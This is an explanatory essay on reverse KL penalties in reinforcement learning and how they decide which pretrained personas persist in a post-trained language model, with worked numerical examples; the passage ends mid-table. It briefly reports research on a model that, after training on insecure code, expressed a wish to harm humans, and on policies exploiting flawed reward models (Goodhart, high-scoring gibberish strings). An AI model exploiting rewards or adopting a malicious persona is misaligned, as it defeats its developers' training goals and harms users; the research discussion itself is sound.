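# Reverse KL penalties and which pretrained personas survive reinforcement learning

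## Personas in a pretrained model and the penalty used in reinforcement learning

A large language model is first trained to predict text by a very large number of authors, and it can continue a passage in the voice of almost any of them. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning (RL), which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. The resulting assistant answers most questions in one recognisable voice. In the classic recipe, the score includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence (reverse KL). Whether this penalty preserves the original range of voices depends on how reverse KL treats outputs that the model stops producing, and on how much of the range is left when RL begins.

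### A predictor of many authors

In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts a model's parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next in text from web pages, books, code and forum threads. What comes next depends heavily on who is writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting the rest of a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama, and that continuing a forum thread requires some representation of the participants' goals and tempers. They include a passage completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model after pretraining only), in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing a plausible ending requires some grasp of what David knows and wants.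 A character like this, with its voice, opinions and aims, is called a persona.

This suggests a way of writing the model down. Let x be a prompt, y a response, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the model answers x with y. (The subscript stands for "reference", for a reason that comes with the penalty.) If the personas carry numbers i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad \sum_i w_i(x)=1 .$$

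Here π_i(y | x) is the probability that persona i would write y in response to prompt x, and the prior weight w_i(x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x as persona i. *PICLe* (2024), a paper on drawing out chosen personas through the prompt, uses the same decomposition, with an integral over a continuous family of personas instead of a sum.

The weights depend on the prompt. For example, a model asked only "Should the city widen its ring road?" might answer as a traffic engineer with weight 0.8 and as a residents' campaigner with weight 0.2 (all figures here are invented). Adding a paragraph of planning jargon to the start of the prompt would raise the engineer's weight. The opening words of the response also change the weights. If the campaigner opens with "Those of us who live beside it" with probability 0.05 and the engineer does so with probability 0.0005, the joint probabilities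 are 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0100 for the campaigner and 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004 for the engineer, so the campaigner's weight after those words is about 96%. A few words can determine the persona, and the rest of the response then tends to stay in character. Responses to one prompt therefore fall into clusters, and each cluster of likely outputs is a mode of the distribution.

Treating the model as a mixture of personas is a simplification. Personas overlap, since the engineer and the campaigner would give the same answer to 7 × 8, and one can divide the same distribution into components in more than one way. The network also doesn't store personas as separate parts. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and realising it, but presents this as a functional decomposition that need not match separate modules. Marks and colleagues collect interpretability findings that also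 suggest personas share machinery. Some internal features are active when people in the pretraining text behave sycophantically, secretively or sarcastically, and researchers who inject those features into an assistant produce the same trait in it. These complications don't affect an argument about KL, which depends only on the probabilities of outputs, but they matter more when asking whether a persona that no longer appears in the outputs is still in the network.

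### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give the name "persona selection model" to a view they credit to earlier writers, including Andreas (2022), janus (2022), and Shanahan and colleagues (2023). On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, who speaks in the assistant's turns of a dialogue. One can then predict much of the finished system's behaviour from the Assistant's traits.

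More formally, post-training is close to Bayesian updating. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative). Each training example, a prompt and the response that training reinforces, is evidence that shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted that response and away from those that predicted something else. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears.

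The best-known evidence cited for the persona selection model comes from Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests. The trained model then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. The persona selection model predicts this, since a person who quietly plants vulnerabilities is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same examples no longer have this broad effect, because fulfilling the request is not a sign of malice.

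In terms of the mixture, post-training mostly shifts the weights w_i(x) and sharpens one component. Marks and colleagues allow that the model also learns new things, such as Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, names two doubts about this account. The first is whether it is complete, since post-training might also give the system goals beyond plausible text, and agency that belongs to no persona. On this question, the full post describes views ranging from an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own ends to a neutral engine that merely runs the simulation. The second doubt, which critics pursue further, is whether the account will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. The scale of post-training already grew substantially during 2025.

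The model is a qualitative account of training. It gives the direction in which an example moves the weights but not the distance, which depends on the training procedure.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A base model is awkward to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model with full post-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of training.

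Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on example dialogues with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, and learns the question-and-answer format.

The next stage is preference training, in which people, or a model used in their place, compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that assigns a score to any response. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

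In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newest of the three, a program supplies the score, for instance by checking whether a math answer is correct.

The amount of data used in each training stage has changed a good deal. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT and a million preference pairs, then a small RLVR stage on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, shifted the emphasis to RL. It began with SFT on 100,000 or more reasoning samples, followed by large-scale RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a final round of RL with both checkable rewards and reward models. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models separately and then combine their skills in one student model, which learns from the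 specialists' probabilities on text the student has written. Because the RL stage differs so much between models, results from one recipe may not carry over to another.

The order of the training stages matters for personas because the penalty measures distance from a frozen reference model, which Lambert notes is most often the model after SFT and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. When the reference is the SFT model, the penalty uses the persona prior weights that SFT produced. If the base model wrote a persona readily but SFT made it rare, that persona is rare when RL begins.

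### Reward minus a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the standard objective, which with prompts written in is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The policy π_θ is the model in training, treated as a distribution over responses, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. Prompts x come from a training set D, and 𝔼 denotes an average. The reward r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the frozen reference model. The penalty strength β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. Some authors write λ for the same number, and a few use β for its inverse,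 so their figures need converting. The optimal policy, which maximises J, is the reference model reweighted by reward.

In practice nobody sums over all possible responses. The policy writes a response, both models compute its probability, and the difference between the two logarithms serves as the estimate of the KL. Each response then in effect earns

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

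With β = 0.05, a response that is ten times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 units of reward. A response that is less likely under the policy gains a little.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The average has to run over samples from one distribution or the other, and the choice gives two different quantities:

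$$\text{reverse: }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad
\text{forward: }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} .$$

Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The penalty in J is the reverse one.

Go back to the ring road, and count only who answers. The reference model gives the engineer 0.80 and the campaigner 0.20. Suppose that after RL the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

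- reverse KL = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.20) ≈ 0.211 − 0.030 = 0.181;
- forward KL = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.01) ≈ −0.170 + 0.599 = 0.429.

The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. The campaigner has become twenty times rarer, and that factor of twenty appears in both sums. Forward KL multiplies its logarithm by 0.20, the campaigner's old share, while reverse KL multiplies it by 0.01, the share that remains. Nearly all of the reverse figure comes from the engineer's gain. (The KL over full responses can only be equal or larger, since it also counts changes in how each persona words its answer.)

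When researchers fit one distribution to another, this difference produces the two tendencies Lambert describes. Forward KL is mass-covering because it grows without limit as the fitted distribution's probability for an output that the target regularly produces approaches zero, so the fit spreads over all the target's modes. Reverse KL is mode-seeking because it counts only outputs that the fitted distribution produces, so the fit can settle on some modes and leave out the others. SFT minimises forward KL, with the example data as the target.

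### Why developers use a penalty, and when they leave it out

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without the penalty. If J contained only the expected reward, the policy that maximises it would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or share it among ties. They stress that this follows even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and optimisation finds the true maximum, because any probability on a lower-scoring response lowers the average. In practice, the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive, and they cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. They grant that one might want only the best output for a translation or a summary, though a model that keeps a full distribution can still express its uncertainty.

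The other reason is that the reward is usually flawed. A reward model is a proxy fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and RL finds responses that score well for reasons no human judge would endorse. Lambert describes failed runs whose outputs included repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ended in an absurd answer. He also describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained the policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other.

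Reverse KL is a sensible way to discourage degenerate text. If a garbled string is a billion times likelier under the policy than under the reference, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × ln(10⁹), or about 1.04 units of reward, roughly nine times the deduction for the tenfold case. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving both the diversity and the fluency of the original model. But a policy can lose diversity while staying fluent. If it always answers as the traffic engineer, in good English and with sound arguments, it writes nothing that is improbable under the reference model.

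Developers have varied in how strongly they apply the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert recounts that Ziegler and colleagues, who first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, chose a target KL and used a controller to keep the run near it, adjusting β by at most 2% per update. Developers later settled on a small fixed β (0.05 in one current open-source library) or no penalty. Many RLVR recipes drop the penalty, which Lambert explains by saying that a checking program is much harder to exploit than a reward model. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference model. While training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero in the final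 recipe.

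## What the penalty charges for dropping a persona or adopting a rare one

In the ring-road example, cutting the campaigner's share from 20% to 1% incurs a reverse KL penalty of 0.181 nats, and cutting it to zero raises the penalty to 0.223. Removing the last 1% therefore adds only 0.042 nats, and a short derivation shows why the increase is small.

### Dropping a persona

Take a single prompt, and suppose that no two personas could ever write the same response, so that each response identifies its author. One persona, k, has prior weight w. The policy drops k and scales up everything else until the probabilities again sum to 1:

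$$\pi(y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } y \text{ is one of } k\text{'s responses,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-w} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every response that the policy can still write has become likelier by the same factor, 1/(1−w). The logarithm in the reverse KL is therefore the same for all of them, and averaging a constant changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y\ \text{not from}\ k}\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-w}=-\ln(1-w).$$

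Persona k's own responses add nothing, because each enters the sum multiplied by its probability under the policy, which is now zero.

Dropping a persona adds about 0.01 nats of reverse KL if its weight is 1%, 0.105 if it is 10% and 0.69 if it is 50%. The penalty, in units of reward, is β times this. At β = 0.05, the penalty for dropping a 10% persona is about 0.005, so a change that removes the persona completely still improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than that.

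During training, this penalty is a small deduction from the reward for every response the policy writes (0.005 each, in the 10% case). The training loop never computes a log-ratio for the missing persona's responses, because the policy no longer samples them. The deduction is the same for any missing persona of a given weight, whether it is the residents' campaigner or a spammer.

If the personas overlap, the formula −ln(1−w) still gives an upper limit on the penalty, because removing k's component makes no response more than 1/(1−w) times as likely. If the policy also changes the relative weights of the remaining personas, that change adds to the penalty.

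How much worse must a persona score before dropping it pays? If its responses earn Δ less on average than everyone else's, removing it raises the average reward by wΔ. Removal then beats leaving the model alone when

$$\Delta>\beta\,\frac{-\ln(1-w)}{w}.$$

At β = 0.05 the threshold is 0.050 for a 1% persona, 0.053 for a 10% persona and 0.069 for a 50% persona. It hardly depends on w, because a small persona costs little to drop but dropping it also gains little. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a 10% persona that is right six percentage points less often than the rest is already past the threshold. (This compares dropping the persona with leaving it whole; the policy that maximises J shrinks it instead.)

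### The same removal under forward KL

The reference model still writes as persona k a fraction w of the time, and in forward KL each of those responses contributes the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero, so the removal costs infinity. Shrinking a 10% persona in stages, with the others scaled up in proportion, shows how the two directions part:

| Share left of a 10% persona | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
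|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.367 |
| one in a million | 0.105 | 1.056 |
| none | 0.105 | infinite |

Halving the persona's share gives about the same forward and reverse figures. After that, every further tenfold cut adds roughly 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 nats to the forward figure, which has no upper bound, while the reverse figure has almost reached its ceiling when 0.1% is left. A language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability, so no real model quite reaches the limit in the last row.

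Pretraining minimises forward KL to its corpus. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the contrast between the two directions to Bishop's textbook and to Minka, derives from this the broad support of a trained model, which has to leave some probability on everything in the data. So a rare author in the corpus has a kind of protection during pretraining that the RL penalty doesn't extend to a rare persona. (Using forward KL as the penalty has complications of its own.)

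Reverse KL pushes a shrinking persona's share back up by giving a bonus to responses that have become less likely. At β = 0.05, a response from a persona cut from 10% to 0.1% gains 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23 units of reward. But the bonus applies only when the policy samples such a response. If the persona's share is 0.1% on every prompt, a batch of 512 responses has about a 40% chance of containing one from it. If the share falls to one in a million, the bonus rises to 0.58, but the chance drops to about 0.05%.

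### Adopting a rare persona

Suppose the policy answers only as persona i, with the same response distribution π_i that i has in the reference model. The reference model is a mixture in which i has prior weight w, so π_ref(y) is at least w π_i(y), and no response becomes more than 1/w times as likely. The reverse KL is therefore at most −ln w, and it equals −ln w when the personas' responses don't overlap.

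OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an identity that applies to both dropping a persona and adopting a rare one. If we sample from a distribution and keep the first sample that falls in a chosen subset, the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. We can drop a persona by sampling until any other persona answers, or adopt one by sampling until that persona answers. Adopting a persona with a probability of one in a million takes a million samples on average.

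| Prior weight w | Cost of dropping, nats | In reward at β = 0.05 | Cost of adopting, nats | In reward at β = 0.05 | In reward at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.005 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| one in a million | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | 13.8 | 0.69 | 0.014 |

Under reverse KL, the penalty for collapsing onto a single mode depends on how much probability that mode held to begin with. The penalty is small if the mode held most of the probability, and 13.8 nats if it held one part in a million. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, describes the collapse as free of penalty, which is nearly right in the first case but not the second.

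How much 13.8 nats matters depends on β and the scale of the rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then at β = 0.05 the rare persona must be right 69 percentage points more often than the existing mixture to offset the penalty. At β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as commonly used, 1.4 points are enough. Settling on a common persona incurs little penalty at either value. The penalty strongly discourages adopting a rare one only when β is large relative to the differences in reward.

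Best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses and keeps the one that scores highest, helps show how large a nat is. Its KL is usually estimated as ln n − (n−1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4. OpenAI found that best-of-4 already gave a significant boost to human preferences, and dropping a persona that writes half of all responses would take only slightly more KL, about 0.69 nats. The comparison is rough, because *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the usual estimate can be far from the true value.

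The penalty for adopting a persona doesn't grow with the length of the response. Suppose the policy always answers as the campaigner, which incurs a penalty of −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, and a response opens with "Those of us who live beside it". The campaigner writes that opening with probability 0.05 and the reference mixture with probability 0.0104, so the opening contributes ln(0.05/0.0104) = 1.57 nats. After those words, the reference model is also almost certainly writing as the campaigner, so the rest of the response can add only 0.04 nats, however long it is.

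*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of bound for an agent that a KL constraint holds close to a Bayesian predictor of human behaviour. This predictor is a mixture of hypotheses about what the human will do next. If a fixed share of the mixture predicts reward-seeking behaviour from some point on, the agent can seek reward from then on while the total KL stays below minus the logarithm of that share.

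A policy can also adopt a rare persona only some of the time. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that producing something of prior probability q in a fraction α of responses gives a KL divergence of about α ln(α/q), when α is small but much larger than q. For a one-in-a-million persona used in 1% of responses, the approximation gives 0.092 nats and the exact figure is 0.082, both less than the divergence from dropping a 10% persona. The policy also gains less reward than it would by adopting the rare persona outright. Per response written in that persona, the divergence is 8.2 nats, compared with 13.8 for adopting it outright.

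Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly and found one that no persona would write, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. Using that string in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. By contrast, when β is small, reinforcement learning can make the model adopt a fluent character that it originally played once in a million responses.

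### One Gaussian and two peaks

Most explanations of mode-seeking and mass-covering show a single Gaussian, or bell curve, fitted to a target with two peaks. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes a version of this picture. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3. The fitted curve can have any centre and width. Two candidates are a narrow curve on the right-hand peak and a wide one centred at 0 with the target's overall standard deviation, about 3.2.

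| Fitted curve | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on one peak | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Wide, spanning both | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve than for the wide one. The narrow curve's penalty is −ln 0.5, the same as for a persona of weight one half, because it reproduces one half of the target and omits the other. The wide curve's penalty is higher because it peaks around 0, where the target has almost no probability. Forward KL is lower for the wide curve, since the narrow one gives almost no probability to half of what the target produces.

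Neither curve fits well, and the familiar contrast between them arises because the Gaussian family is too simple to match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues repeat the exercise with a flexible family that gives each possible output its own adjustable probability. Both directions of KL then lead to a close match with both peaks. If the family contains the target, both directions reach their minimum at the target itself.

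A large language model already represents many personas, so it is not a one-peaked family. In RL, the policy normally has the same architecture as the reference model and starts as a copy of it. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) call the Gaussian example an imperfect proxy for language models and replace it with a small softmax model, in which one layer of weights turns a vector for each context into probabilities for the next token. When there are few enough contexts for the layer to fit them all, the direction of KL makes almost no difference to how spread out the predictions are. With more contexts than the layer can fit, forward KL makes the predictions more spread out than the target and reverse KL makes them less so. With even more contexts, reverse KL also makes them more spread out than the target, so it doesn't always concentrate the predictions,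 even when the model is too simple to fit the target.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a policy learning a target with two peaks, an old one representing what a model already knows and a new one representing a task it must learn. They trained the policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost. A policy with one Gaussian lost 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL, as the textbook picture would suggest. The ranking reversed when the policy had two Gaussians with an adjustable balance between them. That policy lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the spare Gaussian onto the new peak and left the overlap with the old peak largely intact.

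The picture also misleads when people apply it to the penalty. At the start of RL the policy usually equals the reference model, so the reverse KL is zero, its minimum. If every response earned the same reward, the penalty would hold the policy there, with all its personas. The pull toward one persona has to come from the reward or from chance in the sampling, and the penalty resists that pull only weakly.

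The flexible case may not apply in practice. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the two directions of KL agree only if the model has enough capacity and the optimiser reaches the global optimum, and that these conditions rarely hold when a small model learns to imitate a large one. Capacity is less of a concern in RL, where the policy and reference are the same size, but the optimiser may still fall short of the optimum. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows that even when a model can represent its target fully, reverse KL can move probability onto a subset of the target's likely categories within a few gradient steps. An RL run that stops early may therefore keep fewer personas than the optimal policy would.

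## Which personas the optimal policy keeps

For each prompt, one policy maximises J, and a short formula gives it exactly. Training would reach this policy if the optimiser were perfect and the network could represent any distribution. If the policy gives a persona almost no probability, the cause is the reward, the persona's prior weight or β, and better training would not bring the persona back.

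### Reference probability times exponentiated reward

Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. Multiply each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To check that this policy maximises J, solve the formula for the reward, r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel:

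$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*. For any other policy, J is lower by exactly β KL(π‖π\*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity.

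Adding a constant to every reward leaves π\* unchanged, because the constant cancels against Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the strength of the penalty depends on β relative to the scale of the rewards. If developers take the trained policy as the new reference and run RL again with the same reward and β, the result is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β), the same as a single round with β halved.

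Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A reward difference of 0.1 between two responses gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 0.05 and 148 at β = 0.02, so a smaller β makes the evidence stronger. RL is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior that one can't sample from by fitting a distribution that one can. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, in which a developer chooses a target distribution and then trains the model toward it.

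This reading is useful in practice because it separates cases where the developer specifies a bad target from cases where training fails to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian account is incomplete. It doesn't explain why average reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues found, and it gives little help in choosing training settings.

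### New weights for the personas

Now put the mixture of personas into the formula. Adding up π\* over everything that persona i might write gives its new weight:

$$w_i^*=\frac{w_i\,M_i}{\sum_j w_j\,M_j},\qquad M_i=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

In the optimal policy, each persona's weight is its prior weight times M_i, the average of exp(r/β) over that persona's own responses, normalised so that the weights sum to one. Each persona's distribution over responses also changes, from π_i(y) to π_i(y) exp(r(y)/β)/M_i.

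Because M_i averages an exponential of the reward, high-scoring responses raise it out of proportion to their frequency. Suppose a steady persona scores 0.8 on every response, while an erratic one scores 0.5 on 99 responses out of 100 and 1.0 on the other. Their average rewards are 0.8 and 0.505. At β = 0.1, the steady persona's M is e⁸, or about 2,981, and the erratic persona's is 0.99e⁵ + 0.01e¹⁰, or about 367, so the steady persona's weight relative to the erratic one's grows by a factor of about 8. At β = 0.02, the erratic persona's relative weight grows instead, by a factor of about 220. The order changes at about β = 0.043.

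One can express M_i in units of reward as β ln M_i. When β is large this is close to the persona's average reward, and as β shrinks it approaches the reward of the persona's best response. If a persona's rewards follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals m + s²/(2β). A standard deviation of 0.1 is then worth an extra 0.05 of reward at β = 0.1 and an extra 0.25 at β = 0.02. (A real reward has a maximum, so the bell curve stops being a good approximation when β is very small.)

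The erratic persona survives at β = 0.02 in a narrow form. Almost all of its responses in the optimal policy are of a kind that it wrote one time in a hundred in the reference model. A real training run might not reach this policy. If the erratic persona has a prior weight of 5%, its good responses make up one in 2,000 of the reference model's outputs, and in a run that rarely samples them, the persona will mostly appear to earn a reward of 0.5.

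### An analyst, a teacher and a satirist

Take three personas with prior weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and let every response from the analyst earn 1.0, every response from the teacher 0.9 and every response from the satirist 0.5. M_i is then simply exp(r_i/β). Only ratios matter, so divide all three by the analyst's value. At β = 0.1:

- analyst: 0.70 × 1 = 0.7000;
- teacher: 0.25 × e⁻¹ = 0.0920;
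- satirist: 0.05 × e⁻⁵ = 0.0003.

The sum is 0.7923, and dividing by it gives the new weights. At β = 0.02 the exponents are five times as large.

| | Reference model | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst (reward 1.0) | 70% | 88.3% | 99.8% |
| Teacher (reward 0.9) | 25% | 11.6% | 0.24% |
| Satirist (reward 0.5) | 5% | 0.04% | 10⁻¹² |
| Average reward | 0.950 | 0.988 | 0.9998 |
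| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.115 | 0.342 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.267 | 2.146 |

The teacher scores only 0.1 points below the analyst, yet loses more than half of its share at β = 0.1 and 99% of it at β = 0.02. The satirist's share falls to 10⁻¹². *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimal policy and concludes that collapse can't occur, because every action with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability under the optimum. This is correct, but in practice users would never see a persona with a share of 10⁻¹².

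As β falls further, the reverse KL rises toward −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats, its value when the policy drops both the teacher and the satirist. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.02 × 0.342, or about 0.007 units of reward, while average reward rises by 0.050. The forward KL has no such ceiling. Setting π equal to π_ref in the identity above shows that β times the forward KL is how far the untrained model falls short of the optimum. This shortfall is 0.027 at β = 0.1 and 0.043 at β = 0.02.

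### Reward gaps and reference odds

GX-Chen and colleagues compare two responses at a time, which removes Z:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The log odds shift by the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A gap of 0.01, which could easily be noise in a reward model, still multiplies them by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, has the same exponential sensitivity. With an entropy bonus alone, the policy's odds also no longer depend on the reference odds.

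If two responses earn the same reward, the second term is zero and their odds stay as they were in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a small simulated policy over 100 tokens, where training never came to favour the less likely of two equally rewarded modes. They also count this as a failure of diversity, since by their informal definition a distribution is multimodal only if all high-reward samples have a high probability. Their objection is that RL doesn't promote a good answer that was rare to begin with. It doesn't remove that answer either, so equally rewarded personas survive: if the analyst and the teacher both earned 1.0, their odds would stay at 70 to 25.

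When a less likely response earns more, one value of β makes the two equally likely:

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues give an example of two modes with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. According to the formula, the preferred mode should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and in their simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

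The same calculation works when all of a persona's responses earn the same reward. Suppose a common persona starts with weight 95% and earns 0.9, and a rare one starts with weight 5% and earns 1.0. The optimal policy gives them equal weight at β = 0.1/ln 19, or about 0.034. The common persona has more weight above that value and less below it. Both keep a share of at least 10% only if β is between about 0.019 and 0.134. If the reward gap were 0.01 instead, the range would be ten times lower, from about 0.0019 to 0.0134, which doesn't overlap with the first. Reward gaps vary from prompt to prompt, so a single β can't preserve a balance between two personas everywhere. If the more common persona also earns more, as the analyst does, no positive β produces a tie.

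### Is the target to blame, or the direction of KL?

Several papers attribute lost variety to reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds, instead of maintaining several. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers' focus on reverse KL has led them to overlook other divergences as a remedy for lost variety and forgotten skills. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that the objective often specifies a target that is already concentrated, so even perfect optimisation ends in collapse.

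GX-Chen and colleagues are right about this much: the direction of KL alone does not cause collapse, because some rewards produce a varied optimum under reverse KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs an example with a target made of two Gaussians. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely compared with the target, and negative for those it produces too often. The optimal policy then reproduces both peaks exactly.

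The other test keeps the rewards and reverses the penalty. For a forward KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Applying this to the three personas gives the following weights:

| | Reverse penalty, β = 0.1 | Forward penalty, β = 0.1 | Reverse penalty, β = 0.02 | Forward penalty, β = 0.02 |
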